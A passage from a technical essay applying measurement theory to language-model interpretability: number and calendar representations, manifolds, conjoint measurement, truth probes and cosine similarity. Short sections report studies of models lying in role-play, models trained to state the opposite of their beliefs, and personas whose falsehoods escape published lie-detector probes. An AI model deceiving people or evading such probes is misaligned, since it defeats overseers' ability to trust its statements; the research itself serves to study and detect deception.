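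PCA can also mislead. It accounted for only 31% to 60% of the variance in the hidden states, and it may pick up a nuisance attribute that varies a lot, most obviously length. A number gets one digit longer with each power of ten, so the digit count is a logarithmic scale. AlQuabeh and colleagues ran the same analysis on strings of random letters of matching lengths. In Pythia, the letters had a rank correlation of 0.89 and a growth factor of 0.53, almost the same as the numbers. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because PCA accounted for less of the variance with letters than with numbers, and in LLaMA-2 the letters' rank correlation was much weaker (0.45). But for Pythia, this experiment barely distinguishes compressed magnitude from string length.

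Cacioli's main analysis compares the distances between all 325 pairs of hidden states for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, without choosing a direction. On a linear scale, the gap between 700 and 1,000 is larger than the gap between 1 and 10 (300 against 9). On a logarithmic scale it is smaller, because 1,000 is only 1.4 times 700, while 10 is ten times 1. An interval scale preserves this order of differences. Cacioli repeated the analysis with durations and with lengths in space, and the rank correlations were higher for logarithmic than for linear spacing in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of magnitude and 16 layers. In Llama's best layers, logarithmic distance accounted for 83% to 88% of the variance in the distances between number states, and linear distance for 14% to 32%.

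Digit count explained less of the variance in the distances here than log-magnitude did. It explained 8% to 15% with log-magnitude held fixed, while log-magnitude explained 55% to 63% with digit count held fixed. However, Cacioli notes that any smooth compression, not just a logarithm, would produce similar correlations, and for durations a power function fitted better than a logarithm in 9 of Llama's 16 layers.

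Hidden states for durations and lengths also fail a more basic requirement of a homomorphism, which is that equal things get equal numbers. "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" had different hidden states, and equal magnitudes in different units were less similar than different magnitudes in the same unit. The hidden states therefore reflect how a duration is worded as well as how long it is, so a good fit to logarithmic spacing doesn't make their distances a measure of time.

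Cacioli thinks linear probe results and logarithmic distances are compatible because a smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches. They can also be compatible over the whole range. Suppose a network represented each number n from 1 to 1,000 by the two entries 10 × log₁₀ n and n/1000. A linear probe on the second entry would recover n exactly, and one on the first would recover its logarithm exactly. The distance from 1 to 10 would be about 10, and the distance from 700 to 1,000 only about 1.6, so the distances would look logarithmic. Giving more weight to the second entry would change the distances, so they also depend on how the entries are weighted. "The network encodes numbers linearly" is therefore too vague to test until somebody specifies whether it refers to one direction or to distances.

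### Circles and curves

Some attributes have a spacing that no single score can preserve. Engels and others found weekdays and months arranged in circles in GPT2-small and Mistral 7B, and Lee and colleagues later listed them among the counterexamples to the claim that networks represent every feature as a direction. Suppose a single score put all neighbouring days, including Sunday and Monday, the same nonzero distance apart. Going once around the week would then take seven steps of equal size, each up or down, and end where it began, which is impossible because seven is odd. A probe trained on the numbers 1 to 7 for Monday to Sunday will put Sunday and Monday furthest apart, because their labels are 7 and 1. Two scores can keep all neighbours equally far apart, for example cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7) for day k.

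Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such shapes to the statistics of text. How often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry produces a circle in simple word-embedding models, and report that their predictions also match large language models. If they are right, the hidden states preserve the spacing of the calendar because text does, and could get the spacing wrong where the way people write about months doesn't follow the calendar.

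Researchers call a circle or curve of this kind a *representation manifold*. A manifold can also preserve an attribute's order without preserving its spacing. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) distinguish two claims. The weaker claim is that attribute values and points on the manifold correspond one to one and continuously, so nearby values have nearby points. The stronger claim, called *isometry*, is that distances between values match distances between points, measured along the manifold. On a circle of radius 1, a quarter turn covers a distance of 1.57 along the circle and a half turn covers twice that, but the straight-line distances are 1.41 and 2.

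Modell and colleagues prove that path lengths are right under a fairly mild condition. Scale all hidden states to length 1, and suppose that for nearby values z and z′ the cosine similarity is a smooth function g of the squared attribute distance d², with g decreasing at zero. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so for small d

|φ(z) − φ(z′)|² ≈ −2g′(0) d²

where φ(z) is the hidden state for z and g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. Every short step on the manifold is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the matching step in the attribute. If we add up the steps, whole paths are longer by the same factor, which is only a choice of unit. The condition says nothing about the cosine of values that are far apart. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) also cautions that cosine distance departs from distance in meaning for concepts that are far apart.

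GPT2-small represents the years 1900 to 1999 in almost perfect order but spaces them unevenly. Modell and colleagues measured each year's position along the curve, starting from 1900, and found a rank correlation of over 0.99 with the calendar. Recent years were further apart than earlier ones. The researchers then measured time by log(2019 − year), since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with these distances in time.

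This second result is weaker evidence than a correlation predicted in advance, because Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm after ordinary years had failed. If a curve preserves order, its spacing is always perfect on some scale, since one can define distance in time as distance along the curve. The result is still some evidence, because the formula is simple and has a natural reference year. A proper test would check whether the formula fits a model with a different release date equally well when it uses that date.

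The match was better for dates within a year. In a text-embedding model from OpenAI, path lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with distance around the unadjusted calendar. Path lengths between colours matched the colour wheel less closely. Both results hold only for hidden states reduced to their first few principal components, and the discarded components also had visible structure. The method estimates paths by connecting each point to its nearest neighbours, and one false connection can create a large shortcut. Modell and colleagues say researchers often have to remove such connections by hand.

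They also found that two-dimensional pictures can make manifolds look simpler than they are. The weekday and month circles, for example, bend noticeably in a third dimension. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model that counts the characters in a line of text to decide where to break it. The counts form a one-dimensional curve that ripples through several dimensions. Modell and colleagues suggest that manifolds may bend because a bent curve is more useful to the network. If a curve has z on one axis and z² on another, the next layer can compute both with linear operations, whereas from a straight line it could only get z. But straight-line distances between points on a bent curve are a poor measure of differences in the attribute.

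*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares hidden states with the model's behaviour instead of a human scale. It measures path lengths between concepts along the manifold of hidden states and along a manifold of the model's output probabilities, then correlates the two to get an *isometry score*. This avoids assuming that the network should space years as a calendar does. Which distance to use is still open to debate, and *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) points to a proposal to derive it from differences between output distributions instead of ordinary distances between hidden states.

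A clear shape found for one attribute can also belong to another. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied three language models doing two-digit addition and multiplication. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape found for "last digit" may be the shape for the product of the last digits. They fitted six candidate shapes, including a line and a circle, to each concept. In all 338 cases where the evidence strongly favoured one exact shape, it was a torus or a helix with a changing radius. After removing the directions of related concepts and fitting the shapes again, they classified 81% of 1,330 shapes as inherited from related concepts and 19% as the concept's own.

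The 81% partly reflects a strict rule. A shape counted as the concept's own only if the evidence for it *rose* after the removal, but removing shared directions will often delete some of the concept's own signal. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues expected the last digit in multiplication to be classed as "inherited", because it is a function of the product. The exact share is therefore hard to interpret, but the test addresses whether a shape is the concept's own or inherited, which a good circular fit doesn't settle.

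### Attributes without a ruler

Toxicity and favourableness have no independent scale, as dates have in the calendar and places have on a map. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to use judgments of order alone to test whether such an attribute has meaningful spacing. Their theory, *additive conjoint measurement*, applies when two factors jointly affect the attribute. The test is whether we can assign a number f to each level of one factor and a number g to each level of the other so that the sums f + g put all combinations in the observed order.

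No one appears to have published a use of this test on probe scores, so the following example uses invented data. Suppose nine restaurant reviews combine three levels of service with three levels of food, and readers rank the reviews from least favourable (1) to most favourable (9).

| | Bad food | Fine food | Excellent food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude service | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Adequate service | 2 | 6 | 8 |
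| Kind service | 5 | 7 | 9 |

*Single cancellation* requires that if one level of service is better than another with one kind of food, it is better with every kind of food. The same must hold for kinds of food across levels of service. The table satisfies this, because the ranks increase along every row and down every column. But single cancellation only guarantees that each factor has a consistent order.

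*Double cancellation* is about the size of the steps. Let a, b and c be any three levels of service and x, y and z any three levels of food. The condition is:

if (a, y) ≿ (b, x) and (b, z) ≿ (c, y), then (a, z) ≿ (c, x)

where ≿ means "is at least as favourable as". To see why sums require it, write the two premises as f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x) and f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y). If we add them and cancel f(b) and g(y) from both sides, the result is f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x).

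Let a, b and c be rude, adequate and kind service, and x, y and z bad, fine and excellent food. Rude service with fine food (rank 3) ranks above adequate service with bad food (rank 2), so (a, y) ≿ (b, x) holds. Adequate service with excellent food (rank 8) ranks above kind service with fine food (rank 7), so (b, z) ≿ (c, y) holds. Rude service with excellent food should therefore rank at least as high as kind service with bad food. But it ranks lower (4 against 5), so no choice of f and g can reproduce this ranking.

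If the readers had ranked those two reviews the other way round, with rude service and excellent food at 5 and kind service and bad food at 4, adding a score for service to a score for food could reproduce their ranking. For example, rude, adequate and kind service could score 0, 4 and 6, and bad, fine and excellent food 0, 5 and 8. The sums would then be 0, 5 and 8 for rude service, 4, 9 and 12 for adequate service, and 6, 11 and 14 for kind service, which is the right order.

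Other numbers would also fit the ranking, but the ranking restricts their spacing. Rude service with excellent food (5) ranks below adequate service with fine food (6), so the step from fine to excellent food is smaller than the step from rude to adequate service. Kind service with fine food (7) ranks below adequate service with excellent food (8), so the step from adequate to kind service is smaller than the step from fine to excellent food. The step from rude to adequate service must therefore be larger than the step from adequate to kind. Readers ranked only whole reviews, yet their ranking gives the order of two differences, which is what an interval scale needs. With more levels and some further axioms, f and g become interval scales with a common unit.

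We could then check the probe against the readers' ranking. If its output rose more from adequate to kind service than from rude to adequate, with the food held fixed, its spacing would be wrong, even if it ranked all nine reviews correctly within each row and column.

The ranking must not come from the probe itself. If service and food each add their own vector to the hidden state, the probe output w·h + b is a sum of a service term and a food term. The output then passes every cancellation test for any w, including one that has nothing to do with favourableness. If the network combines them in a more complicated way, the outputs may fail, but that would be evidence about the network and the probe. Neither result would show whether favourableness has a quantitative structure.

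A 3 × 3 table is also a fairly weak test. There are 42 ways to rank the nine reviews without ties so that better service and better food always help, and 36 of them satisfy double cancellation. Larger tables are stricter tests. Readers also contradict themselves and each other, which calls for the statistical versions of the test that psychologists have developed. Even a clear failure would not prove that favourableness has no quantitative structure. Readers may care less about the food when the staff are rude, in which case the effects of service and food do not add, but those of another pair of factors might.

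For attributes of the network itself, such as its preferences, the order could come from its choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, on the probabilities that models give to answer options. It does not test cancellation or use hidden states, but similar choices could fill in a table like the one above. A researcher could offer the model options that combine two features, such as price and quality, and rank them by its choices before looking at any probe.

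## Do the scores of truth probes obey logic and probability?

Testing a score for favourableness requires readers to rank reviews. A score for truth is easier to test in one respect, because logic fixes many relations between sentences in advance. If "Paris is in France" is true, then "Paris is not in France" is false. Similarly, "Paris is in France and Oslo is in Norway" cannot be more probable than either part alone. These relations hold even when nobody knows the facts. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we know the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, although we can't say which.

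A *truth probe* is a probe whose scores are supposed to track whether a statement is true, or whether the network takes it to be true. If the scores are degrees of belief, or *credences*, they should obey the probability axioms, which imply that

Pr(p) + Pr(not-p) = 1

Pr(p and q) ≤ Pr(p)

Pr(p or q) = Pr(p) + Pr(q), if p and q cannot both be true

The last rule has the same form as the rule for rods, with "or" in place of joining end to end.

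### Can rescaling repair an incoherent probe?

Suppose a probe gives p a score of 0.8 and not-p a score of 0.7. These add up to 1.5, so they aren't probabilities. But perhaps only their order matters, in which case we may rescale them with any strictly increasing function g. If g(0.8) = 0.6 and g(0.7) = 0.4, the rescaled scores add up to 1.

Suppose the same probe gives q a score of 0.6 and not-q a score of 0.5. Because g is strictly increasing, g(0.6) is less than g(0.8) and g(0.5) is less than g(0.7). So if g(0.8) and g(0.7) add up to 1, then g(0.6) and g(0.5) add up to less than 1, which means no strictly increasing function can make both pairs add up to 1.

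If two pairs have different scores, one of them must have both the higher top score and the lower bottom score. For a finite set of pairs, this condition is also sufficient. It depends only on the order of the scores, so one can check it on raw direction scores that were never meant to be probabilities. The rule for "and" also depends only on order, because if a probe scores "p and q" above p, every increasing function preserves that order.

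### Training a probe to be consistent

The simplest truth directions come from statements labelled true or false. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark use the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, a method they call mass-mean probing. They conclude that sufficiently large language models represent truth linearly.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels, called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). It trains a probe with outputs s between 0 and 1 on pairs of a statement and its negation, by minimising the sum of two penalties:

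consistency loss = (1 − s(p) − s(not-p))²

confidence loss = the smaller of s(p) and s(not-p), squared

The confidence loss penalises a probe for answering 0.5 to everything, which would give a consistency loss of zero. But it also makes the outputs useless as credences, because training pushes them towards 0 and 1 however unsure the network may be. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that scores of 0.6 and 0.4 are perfectly consistent but have a confidence loss of 0.16, whereas 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of only 0.0001.

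CCS trains a probe to make the two scores add up to 1, so we can't count this sum as evidence that the probe measures belief. Levinstein and Herrmann demonstrated this by training CCS probes on the language model LLaMA-30B, using simple statements about science and companies, about half of them true.

| Layer | Total loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
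| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 57% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The losses are tiny, but the accuracies are close to chance. In the last layer and layer 56, the probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not". A score that is 1 for every affirmative sentence and 0 for every negated one satisfies the rule for negation perfectly. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by standardising the hidden states of affirmative and negated statements separately, but that didn't work here.

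A detector of negation would fail a stricter test that added the rules for "and" and "or". But some scores obey all of these rules and still do not measure truth. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the property of being true in some other possible world. If every statement in that world is either true or false, and not both, a score for this property obeys logic as well as a score for actual truth does.

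CCS has performed better on a newer model. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trained it on LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart. Its accuracy on topics left out of the training data was 84.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points between training runs. Such a large spread would be expected if the penalties allow several different solutions.

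### Why probes stumble over "not"

Training on labelled statements does not guarantee that a probe handles negation either. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained small neural networks as probes on labelled statements, following a method by Azaria and Mitchell. On scientific facts, a topic absent from their training data, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On the negations of such statements they were right only 37% to 41% of the time. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the scientific facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

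Bürger and colleagues offer an explanation that also accounts for the scores below chance. They approximate the hidden state of a statement on topic i as

h ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τπ t_P

where μᵢ is the average hidden state for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and π is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. Along t_P, true affirmative statements score higher than false ones, but with negated statements the order is reversed.

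A difference of means computed only from affirmative statements is proportional to t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, true and false ones differ by 2(t_G − t_P), so along that direction their scores differ by

2(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_G and t_P are equally long, the probe can't separate true negations from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe scores false negations above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

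In LLaMA3-8B, scores along t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98 across six topics. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier, called TTPD, that uses a statement's score along t_G and adjusts the threshold according to whether the statement is affirmative or negated. They compared its accuracy with that of three other probes on new topics and on lies told in role-play, such as an estate agent's denial that a house has termites.

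| Probe | New topics | Lies in role-play |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 93.8 ± 1.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 79 ± 8% |
| Difference of means | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 90.5 ± 1.5% |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4% | 73 ± 12% |

The role-play test used only 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, which the first author sorted by hand. The model mostly lied when the scenario gave it a reason to, so a probe could score well by detecting the incentive instead of the lie. TTPD correctly classified 82% of the honest replies given despite an incentive to lie, but there were only six such replies.

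The general direction also separated true from false for German translations and for statements joined by "and" or "or", although the training data contained none of these. Adding "and" and "or" statements to the training data improved the result only slightly. These results are good evidence that the direction is not tied to one sentence form, but they don't test the probability rule for "and". A probe can classify every conjunction correctly and still score "p and q" above p, as long as both scores fall on the correct side of the threshold.

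### The right order within a topic, the wrong order between topics

A probe can have a high AUROC and still misclassify many statements. When Bürger and colleagues held out the statements about cities, TTPD misclassified about 200 of them, all false, even though its AUROC on that dataset was 1.0. Every true statement scored higher than every false one, but some false ones still scored above the threshold learned from other topics.

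Suppose true and false statements about cities score 5 and 2, while true and false translations score 1 and −3. The AUROC is 1 within each topic, but a false statement about a city scores higher than a true translation. These scores don't show that the network is more confident in the statement about the city than in the translation. In the formula above, the difference between topics comes from μᵢ, since each topic's average hidden state can have its own score along t_G.

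Such offsets can cause the failure that no rescaling can fix. If p and not-p are about cities and q and not-q are about translations, a higher offset for cities can raise the scores of both p and not-p above those of both q and not-q. One could subtract a different offset for each topic, but this requires knowing the topic of every statement and having enough examples to estimate each topic's average.

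### A direct test of coherence

None of these experiments checked whether the scores obey the probability axioms. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) checked this in 12 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. The probe came from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) and gives each statement three probabilities, for true (T), false (F) and neither (N). The training examples for "neither" are statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

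Dies and colleagues tested pairs of a statement P that the probe classified as true and a statement x that it did not classify as false. They also probed the hidden state of the conditional "Given x, P". In the logic they adopt, this conditional is neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise it has the same truth value as P. The three sets of probabilities are coherent if and only if

T(given x, P) ≤ T(P)

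F(given x, P) ≤ F(P)

F(x) ≤ N(given x, P) ≤ N(P) + F(x)

The first line closely resembles the rule for "and", because the conditional is true only if P is true and x is not false.

In every model and domain, at most 0.21% of the pairs met all of these conditions. Because even a violation of 0.001 counts as a failure, Dies and colleagues also measured how far the nine probabilities are from the nearest coherent set. The median distance was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medical treatments and 0.062 for definitions. They describe these distances as modest.

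Errors in individual probabilities may be larger than these distances suggest, because each distance is a root-mean-square change over all nine probabilities. Suppose the probe gives P the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for true, false and neither, gives x 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and gives the conditional 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10. The conditional's probability of "neither" should be at least 0.2, so it is too low by at least 0.10. Its probability of "true" is 0.05 above the limit. Yet the distance to the nearest coherent set is only 0.03.

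Near-coherence is also fairly easy to achieve on these pairs. A probe that ignored x would give "Given x, P" the same probabilities as P. It could violate only the requirement that N(given x, P) be at least F(x), and the violation would be small if F(x) were small. It would help to know how far from coherence such a probe would be. Dies and colleagues also trained their conditional probe on labels that follow the logic used in the test, so some of the coherence may come from training, as with CCS.

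The evidence for a general truth direction is much stronger than the evidence for credences. Within many topics, probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements are good at ranking true statements above false ones, although wording alone can predict truth in some datasets, as described earlier. Their scores can't be reliably compared between topics, and almost none of the probabilities tested directly are exactly coherent.

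### Four standards for belief and one for measurement

We can compare Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for a belief-like representation, introduced earlier, with what measurement theory requires. Their first standard, *accuracy*, applies only to questions on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we would start with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. They chose accuracy over reasonableness because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why a model succeeds at its tasks.

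*Coherence* is closest to the homomorphism condition, because it requires relations among statements to hold among their scores. Herrmann and Levinstein want the scores to follow the probability axioms, at least roughly, and to cover logical combinations of statements. They also want rephrasing not to change the score, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Measurement theory likewise requires equal things to get equal numbers.

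But we can observe which of two rods is longer without using numbers, and coherence gives us no such order for a network's confidence. Logic constrains how "not", "and" and "or" should behave, but it doesn't determine whether a network is more confident that Paris is in France or that Oslo is in Norway. Without that order, every probability function passes the test. To find out which of two claims a person is more confident in, we can offer them a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is true. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for language models, which can't receive the dollar and may not want it. Accuracy partly makes up for the missing order, but only on questions whose answers we already know.

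*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the score works for every subject matter. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, because a network might track truth differently in each domain, which would make it hard for us to read. The requirement is stricter for measurement, because a homomorphism is a single assignment of numbers to all the objects. Comparing credences between topics therefore requires uniform scores, including uniform zero points. The errors on cities show that a direction can be uniform even when its zero point is not. The standard of *use* has no counterpart in the homomorphism condition.

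All four standards can be met to varying degrees, whereas a homomorphism either exists or does not. Allowing degrees seems sensible for belief, but it leaves open how much incoherence is too much.

### Is the probe incoherent, or the network?

People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. Herrmann and Levinstein say that they are coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful, and require no more of language models. A probe's scores of 0.8 for p and 0.7 for not-p may therefore accurately reflect incoherence in the network. But if incoherent scores could always be attributed to the network, no coherence test could count against a probe.

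The same dispute exists about people. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people's choices depend on how the options are described. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, some economists reply that the people may have learned something from what the experimenters did and didn't say. In that case, the people's beliefs may be coherent, and the experimenters may have misread them.

Reading the same hidden states with a different probe can help show whether incoherence comes from the probe or the network. If the incoherence disappears, it came from the first probe. This settles much of the dispute about negation, because hidden states of true and false statements that are mixed together along t_G + t_P separate cleanly along t_G. Similarly, Dies and colleagues found that mass-mean probes departed further from coherence than their main probe did, so at least some of that incoherence came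 from the method. If many probes trained on different statements all found the same pairs incoherent, the incoherence would more likely come from the network. Even then, the wording of the statements could be the cause. Dies and colleagues found that different models tended to share the same unusually fragile beliefs, and they acknowledge that the shared statements and probing method could explain this.

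Behaviour also provides evidence. If a network has high credence in both p and not-p, it should sometimes endorse both when asked in separate conversations, and more often for the pairs whose scores have the highest totals. Dies and colleagues ran a related test. They computed how often the conditional score for a belief stays above a threshold as x varies, and called this share the belief's *stability*. They then paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge the model's answers three times. On average, the model's answers shifted more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The effects were small, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36. This is some evidence that relations among the scores reflect something about the network, but it does not show that any particular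 incoherence is real.

We can also test probes on networks whose beliefs we know from other evidence. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe, and verified their hidden beliefs through their written reasoning. Two kinds of activation probe did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. That score is partly due to Cooney's selection of beliefs that show up in written reasoning. The activation probes' failures are therefore more likely to be faults in the probes, at least if the written reasoning is a good guide to belief.

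When a model plays a character whose beliefs are consistent but false, a probe that follows those beliefs could pass every logical test without tracking the truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* evaluated eight published probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when true and false answers came from the same persona.

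A probe's scores can also be coherent when the network itself is incoherent or mistaken. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine somebody who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle, who is always wrong, and then predicting the opposite of what he says. The forecasts are accurate and may be perfectly coherent, but they are not what the uncle believes. Watching which shares he buys could reveal this.

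## Does cosine similarity measure similarity?

People cite cosines as evidence that two words have similar meanings, that two concepts are unrelated, or that two probes have found the same direction. According to measurement theory, such claims are justified only if the cosine is the same for every equally good choice of vectors and similarity has a structure that angles between vectors can represent.

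### The same predictions with different cosines

A language model has one output vector for each token, which researchers call the token's *unembedding*. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of its last hidden state h with every unembedding and turns the results into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

p(y | h) = exp(h·g_y) / Σ exp(h·g_z)

Here g_y is the unembedding of token y, and the sum runs over all tokens z. Adding the same vector c to every unembedding multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(h·c), so the probabilities stay the same, but the cosines between the unembeddings change. The table starts with the unembeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1).

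| Vector added to both | First unembedding | Second unembedding | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (10, 10) | (11, 10) | (10, 11) | 0.995 |
| (1, −2) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 |

The last two rows work because they move both vectors onto one line through the origin. Nielsen (2026) proves in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* that any two different unembeddings in any softmax classifier can be moved this way.

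Subtracting the average unembedding from all of them removes this freedom. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) assumes this centring, since it doesn't change the model's predictions. But Nielsen also shows that you can't tell which labels are probable for the same inputs from centred cosines, or from cosines between vectors of a fixed length. In an invented example, four labels have the unembeddings (0.28, 0.96), (0.28, −0.96), (−0.28, 0.96) and (−0.28, −0.96). Their average is zero and each has length 1. For the hidden state (20, 0), the first two labels score 5.6 and the others −5.6, so the first two share almost all the probability, although their cosine is −0.84. The first and third labels have a cosine of 0.84, but the third has almost no probability. For the hidden state (0, 20), the first and third labels share almost all the probability instead. So what a cosine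 between unembeddings implies about predictions depends on which hidden states the network produces.

The meaning of cosine similarity between labels also depends on the kind of classifier, as Nielsen and Grivas (2026) show in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*. A *sigmoid* classifier decides about each label separately, and a label applies when h·g is above zero. Adding the same vector to every unembedding can change these decisions, unlike those of a softmax classifier, and the cosines between unembeddings determine which combinations of labels can occur. A softmax classifier ranks label y above label z when h·(g_y − g_z) is above zero, so the possible rankings depend on the cosines between *differences* of unembeddings. For example, suppose two labels have the unembeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). A third label at (1, 1) has the highest score when h is (1,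 1). If we move it to (0.5, 0.5), its cosines with the other two stay the same, but its score is now always the average of theirs, so it can never score higher than both.

### Stretching the axes

Like adding a vector, rescaling the entries of vectors can leave a model's predictions unchanged. In a simple recommender system, every user and every film has a vector, and their dot product predicts how interested the user will be. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. If we triple the first entry of every film's vector and divide the first entry of every user's vector by three, every dot product between a user and a film stays the same. The two films' vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. If we instead triple the users' first entries and divide the films' by three, the cosine is −0.8.

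Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out when training removes this freedom. Their model predicts a table X of users and items by XAB^T, where the rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. They compared two common penalties on large values:

λ|AB^T|² or λ(|XA|² + |B|²)

The first penalty depends only on the product AB^T, which stays the same however we stretch the axes. The solutions have a closed form, so Steck and colleagues could calculate the cosines exactly. When the vectors have as many entries as there are items, one permitted stretch gives an equally good model in which the cosine between *any* two different items is 0, as if no item resembled any other. With the second penalty, stretching one set of vectors changes the penalty, and the solution is unique apart from rotations, which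 don't affect cosines.

Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and three reasonable ways of rescaling one solution gave very different patterns of cosines. The penalty that leaves the cosines arbitrary often predicts new data better than the second penalty, which makes them unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those unique cosines measure similarity in meaning well.

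As in the argument for coordinate-stable probes, we can also replace a hidden state h by Dh, for any invertible matrix D, if the next step is linear and its weights undo the change. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made this replacement in two small trained image classifiers without changing their predictions. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the cosine between two images' hidden states changed by 0.13 on average, and each image kept an average of about 8.4 of its ten nearest neighbours. In a classifier of colour photographs, the cosine changed by only 0.05 on average, but images kept about the same number of neighbours.

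Changing the coordinates can change a vector's nearest neighbours, so even the order of the cosines depends on the coordinates. If every invertible matrix is an admissible transformation, cosine is therefore not an ordinal measure. A suitable matrix can give two vectors any angle strictly between 0° and 180°, unless they already lie on one line, so only cosines of exactly 1 and −1 are always preserved. The statement "these two concept directions are orthogonal" is then meaningless in the technical sense, because its truth depends on the choice of coordinates.

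### What narrows the choice?

Cain inserted the matrices by hand, so the experiment shows what is possible but not what training produces. Many networks also contain operations that rule out most of these matrices. Current language models usually divide each hidden state by its root-mean-square size before a layer processes it. Rotating the hidden states before this division only rotates the result, and the next layer's weights can undo the rotation. Stretching them unevenly changes the divisor by a factor that depends on each hidden state's direction, which no fixed matrix can undo in general. Cosines between hidden states in the middle of such a network are therefore much better determined than we would expect from the argument about linear steps.

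Normalisation does not protect the unembeddings in the same way. After the division in the final normalisation layer, the model typically multiplies each entry of the hidden vector by a learned factor. Doubling one of these factors and halving the matching entry of every unembedding changes the cosines between unembeddings but leaves every output the same.

In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) replies to Steck and colleagues that the problem comes from the training. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, the vectors can no longer be stretched. Dividing by the length after training doesn't fix the problem, because the stretch has already changed the angles. Bouhsine claims to prove that no stretch can keep all the vectors at length 1, but there are exceptions. For example, if the first entries of the four vectors (±1, ±1)/√2 are multiplied by √1.5 and the second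 by √0.5, all four still have length 1, but the cosine between (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 rises from 0 to 0.5. The claim holds when the vectors are varied enough, and a text encoder almost certainly meets that condition because it represents far more texts than it has dimensions. So the objection about arbitrary stretching mostly fails for encoders trained on cosines, such as the image-and-text model CLIP.

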